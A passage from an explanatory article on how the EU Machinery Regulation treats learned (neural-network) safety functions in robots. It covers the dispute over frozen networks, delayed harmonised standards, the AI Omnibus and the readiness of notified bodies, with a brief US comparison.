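Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for including frozen networks. It accepts that the term is ambiguous and that only a small share of AI systems learn in operation, but holds that the danger comes from how a system acquired its behaviour. Nobody wrote the rules that a trained network follows, and freezing the weights does not make those rules easier to understand. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* reaches the same conclusion. The institute, whose certification arm is a notified body, notes that the Regulation singles out these systems because they are dependent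 on data, opaque and autonomous. Its working definition covers software that relies on generalisations from data, whether the training happens before or during use.

Both organisations sell assessments, so they gain from a broad reading. The Danish definition may also be too broad, because it would cover a filter simple enough for an engineer to check by hand, with only two numbers fitted to measurements.

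The ban on hazardous self-made changes also supports the broad reading. A safety function that keeps learning after sale is legal only if none of its changes could be hazardous, which makers can rarely show. If Part A covered only such systems, notified bodies would have to examine products that hardly anyone could lawfully sell, but not the frozen networks that makers use. The broad reading therefore fits the purpose of the rule better, though the narrow one fits its words at least as well. Until a court decides, a maker risks paying for an unnecessary assessment if it follows the broad reading and having sold its robots unlawfully if it follows the narrow one.

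### Three robots

The effect of the dispute depends on what the learned software does and how the maker sells it. The table assumes all networks are frozen.

| Robot | If frozen networks are self-evolving | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a conventional safety controller and a learned grasp planner | maker assesses the robot | maker assesses the robot |
| Arm stopped by a neural person detector sold separately | notified body examines the detector | notified body examines the detector, unless harmonised standards cover it fully |
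| Arm stopped by a neural person detector built into the machine | notified body examines the detector | maker assesses the robot |
| Humanoid whose protective stop relies on learned balance | notified body examines the balance software | maker assesses the robot |

The grasp planner decides how to pick things up, and the conventional controller stops the arm whatever the planner does. Because the planner performs no safety function, it does not fall under Part A on either reading. The maker still has to consider it in the risk assessment, because a bad grasp could drop a heavy part on someone's foot, and the Regulation does not allow anything the machine holds to fall or be ejected. If the safety controller is a separate product, it is a logic unit under Part B.

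The person detector performs a safety function, since the arm will not stop for someone it misses. Sold separately, it is a device that detects people, which Part B covers even if the network never changes. No harmonised standard under the Regulation covers learned detection yet, so its maker would need a notified body however "self-evolving" is read. But Part B has no entry for a detector that a maker builds into its own machine. Part A covers such a detector only if it counts as "self-evolving", so on a narrow reading of that term, a network that would need a notified body if sold separately would not need one when built in.

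The humanoid's maker first has to decide whether balance is a safety function. Walking is part of the robot's ordinary work, but if the robot protects people by kneeling, its protective stop relies on the learned balance software. The maker could avoid the question by using a separate, conventional program for kneeling. If the robot also uses a network to detect people, the analysis of the built-in detector applies to that network too.

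A biped also has trouble meeting requirements unrelated to learning. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over during use, a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation, and an emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The maker of a standing humanoid could keep people out of reach, or argue that the state of the art allows nothing better, but that argument will be hard to sustain if a wheeled robot could do the same job.

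### Standards that are late or about to lapse

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the most urgent standards by January 20, 2026, a year before the Regulation applies. These included standards on learned safety functions, tampering and robotics. EN 50742 was still in its final vote nearly nine months after that date. In August, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation. The Commission can write its own technical specifications when standards are late, but only if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time.

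*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited both parts of the robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, in the Official Journal on September 7, 2026, under the old directive. The same decision repeals the whole list of cited standards from January 20, 2027, so a robot maker can rely on the legal presumption of conformity for only about four and a half months.

Publishing a new list of standards under the Regulation was a priority for the European Commission in April, according to draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Reviewers had almost finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements, and the Commission intended to add restrictions where a standard does not cover a requirement, for example on AI. It had apparently not published the list by early December. If ISO 10218:2025 is listed again, the citation may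 well exclude learned safety functions.

A missing list of harmonised standards would affect conventional products too. The maker of an ordinary robot could still assess it by following ISO 10218, but would itself have to show that this satisfies the law. The maker of a separately sold laser scanner could not self-assess at all, because Part B allows self-assessment only with harmonised standards. Existing certificates reduce the problem somewhat because they stay valid until they expire, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only the new requirements on AI or cybersecurity.

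### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission is also preparing a guide to the Regulation. It published four draft chapters on October 19, 2026, including one on tampering, and its expert group endorsed them on November 5, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, where manufacturers would look for an answer on frozen networks.

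Even an agreed guide would not be binding. At the April meeting, the European trade unions' research institute, ETUI, asked whether the guide could clear up an ambiguity about seat belts on mobile machines. Member states replied that the guide could mention an interpretation, but courts would follow the legal text. The same would apply to the term "self-evolving", so only an amendment or a court ruling can settle its meaning.

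The Commission received many requests, in position papers, to postpone the rules on tampering until they could be aligned with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. It replied that it foresaw no delay. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standards were not ready. That suggestion looks prudent now, because few of the standards are ready.

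### What the AI Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, machines with AI safety functions were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, removed most of the overlap. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The acts must apply by August 2, 2028.

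The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The change does not formally postpone these protections, because the AI Act's duties for AI in products would have started on the same day. But for about 18 months after January 2027, notified bodies will have to examine learned safety functions without detailed legal requirements specific to those functions.

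In the meantime, a maker can use standards that the EU has cited under the AI Act. IBF Solutions reports that one covers quality management at AI providers. Following it may improve how a company organises its work, but is weak evidence that a particular person detector is reliable.

The dispute over frozen networks also affects how the AI Act applies. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a robot doesn't need assessment by a notified body, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI might not apply to it either.

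According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. KAN represents German interests in workplace safety when standards are written. EUROGIP thinks the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Whether notified bodies are ready

Some safety bodies doubt that existing methods are enough to certify learned safety functions. KAN (2021) warned that designers of complex learned systems often cannot explain, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did. An article in DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, states that classical methods cannot rigorously prove AI systems safe, because tiny changes in conditions can alter their behaviour. The insurers' association, DGUV, also holds that AI-based assistance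 systems can support people but cannot count as safety functions. The Regulation is more permissive and allows learned safety functions if a notified body has examined them.

Few notified bodies can certify software that learns yet. The Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to do so, and gives the example of a safety camera that detects people around robots. A shortage could delay sales, and would leave a small number of organisations to decide how often such a system may fail to detect a person.

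The notified bodies have agreed on some common practice. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that when a machine has a built-in learned safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine. This keeps the work manageable, but a detector that recognises people 2 metres away may be good enough for a slow arm and useless for a fast one. The notified body therefore has to state the distance, lighting and postures for which its result holds, and the maker has to keep the machine within those limits.

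Another sheet requires these bodies to be able to check compliance with the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and to meet some of that law's rules for assessors, but they don't need full approval under it. The bodies agreed on this before the AI Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, so the sheet will probably need revision. Certificates last up to five years from the date of issue, even if they are issued before the Regulation applies. A maker that retrains its network every three months could produce 20 versions in that time.

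### The United States

The United States has no comparable approval step for factory robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can act against employers who expose people to recognised hazards, but it has no standard specific to robots and does not certify them before sale. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, although customers often demand it.

An American maker can therefore sell a robot with a learned person detector without any outside examination, and improve the network whenever it likes. If the detector fails, a court may examine the software afterwards, as in the Toyota case. Agility is voluntarily seeking outside certification for Digit. If it sells the robot in the EU after January 20, 2027, certification may be required, because on the broad reading of the regulation a notified body must examine any network that Digit relies on to protect people.
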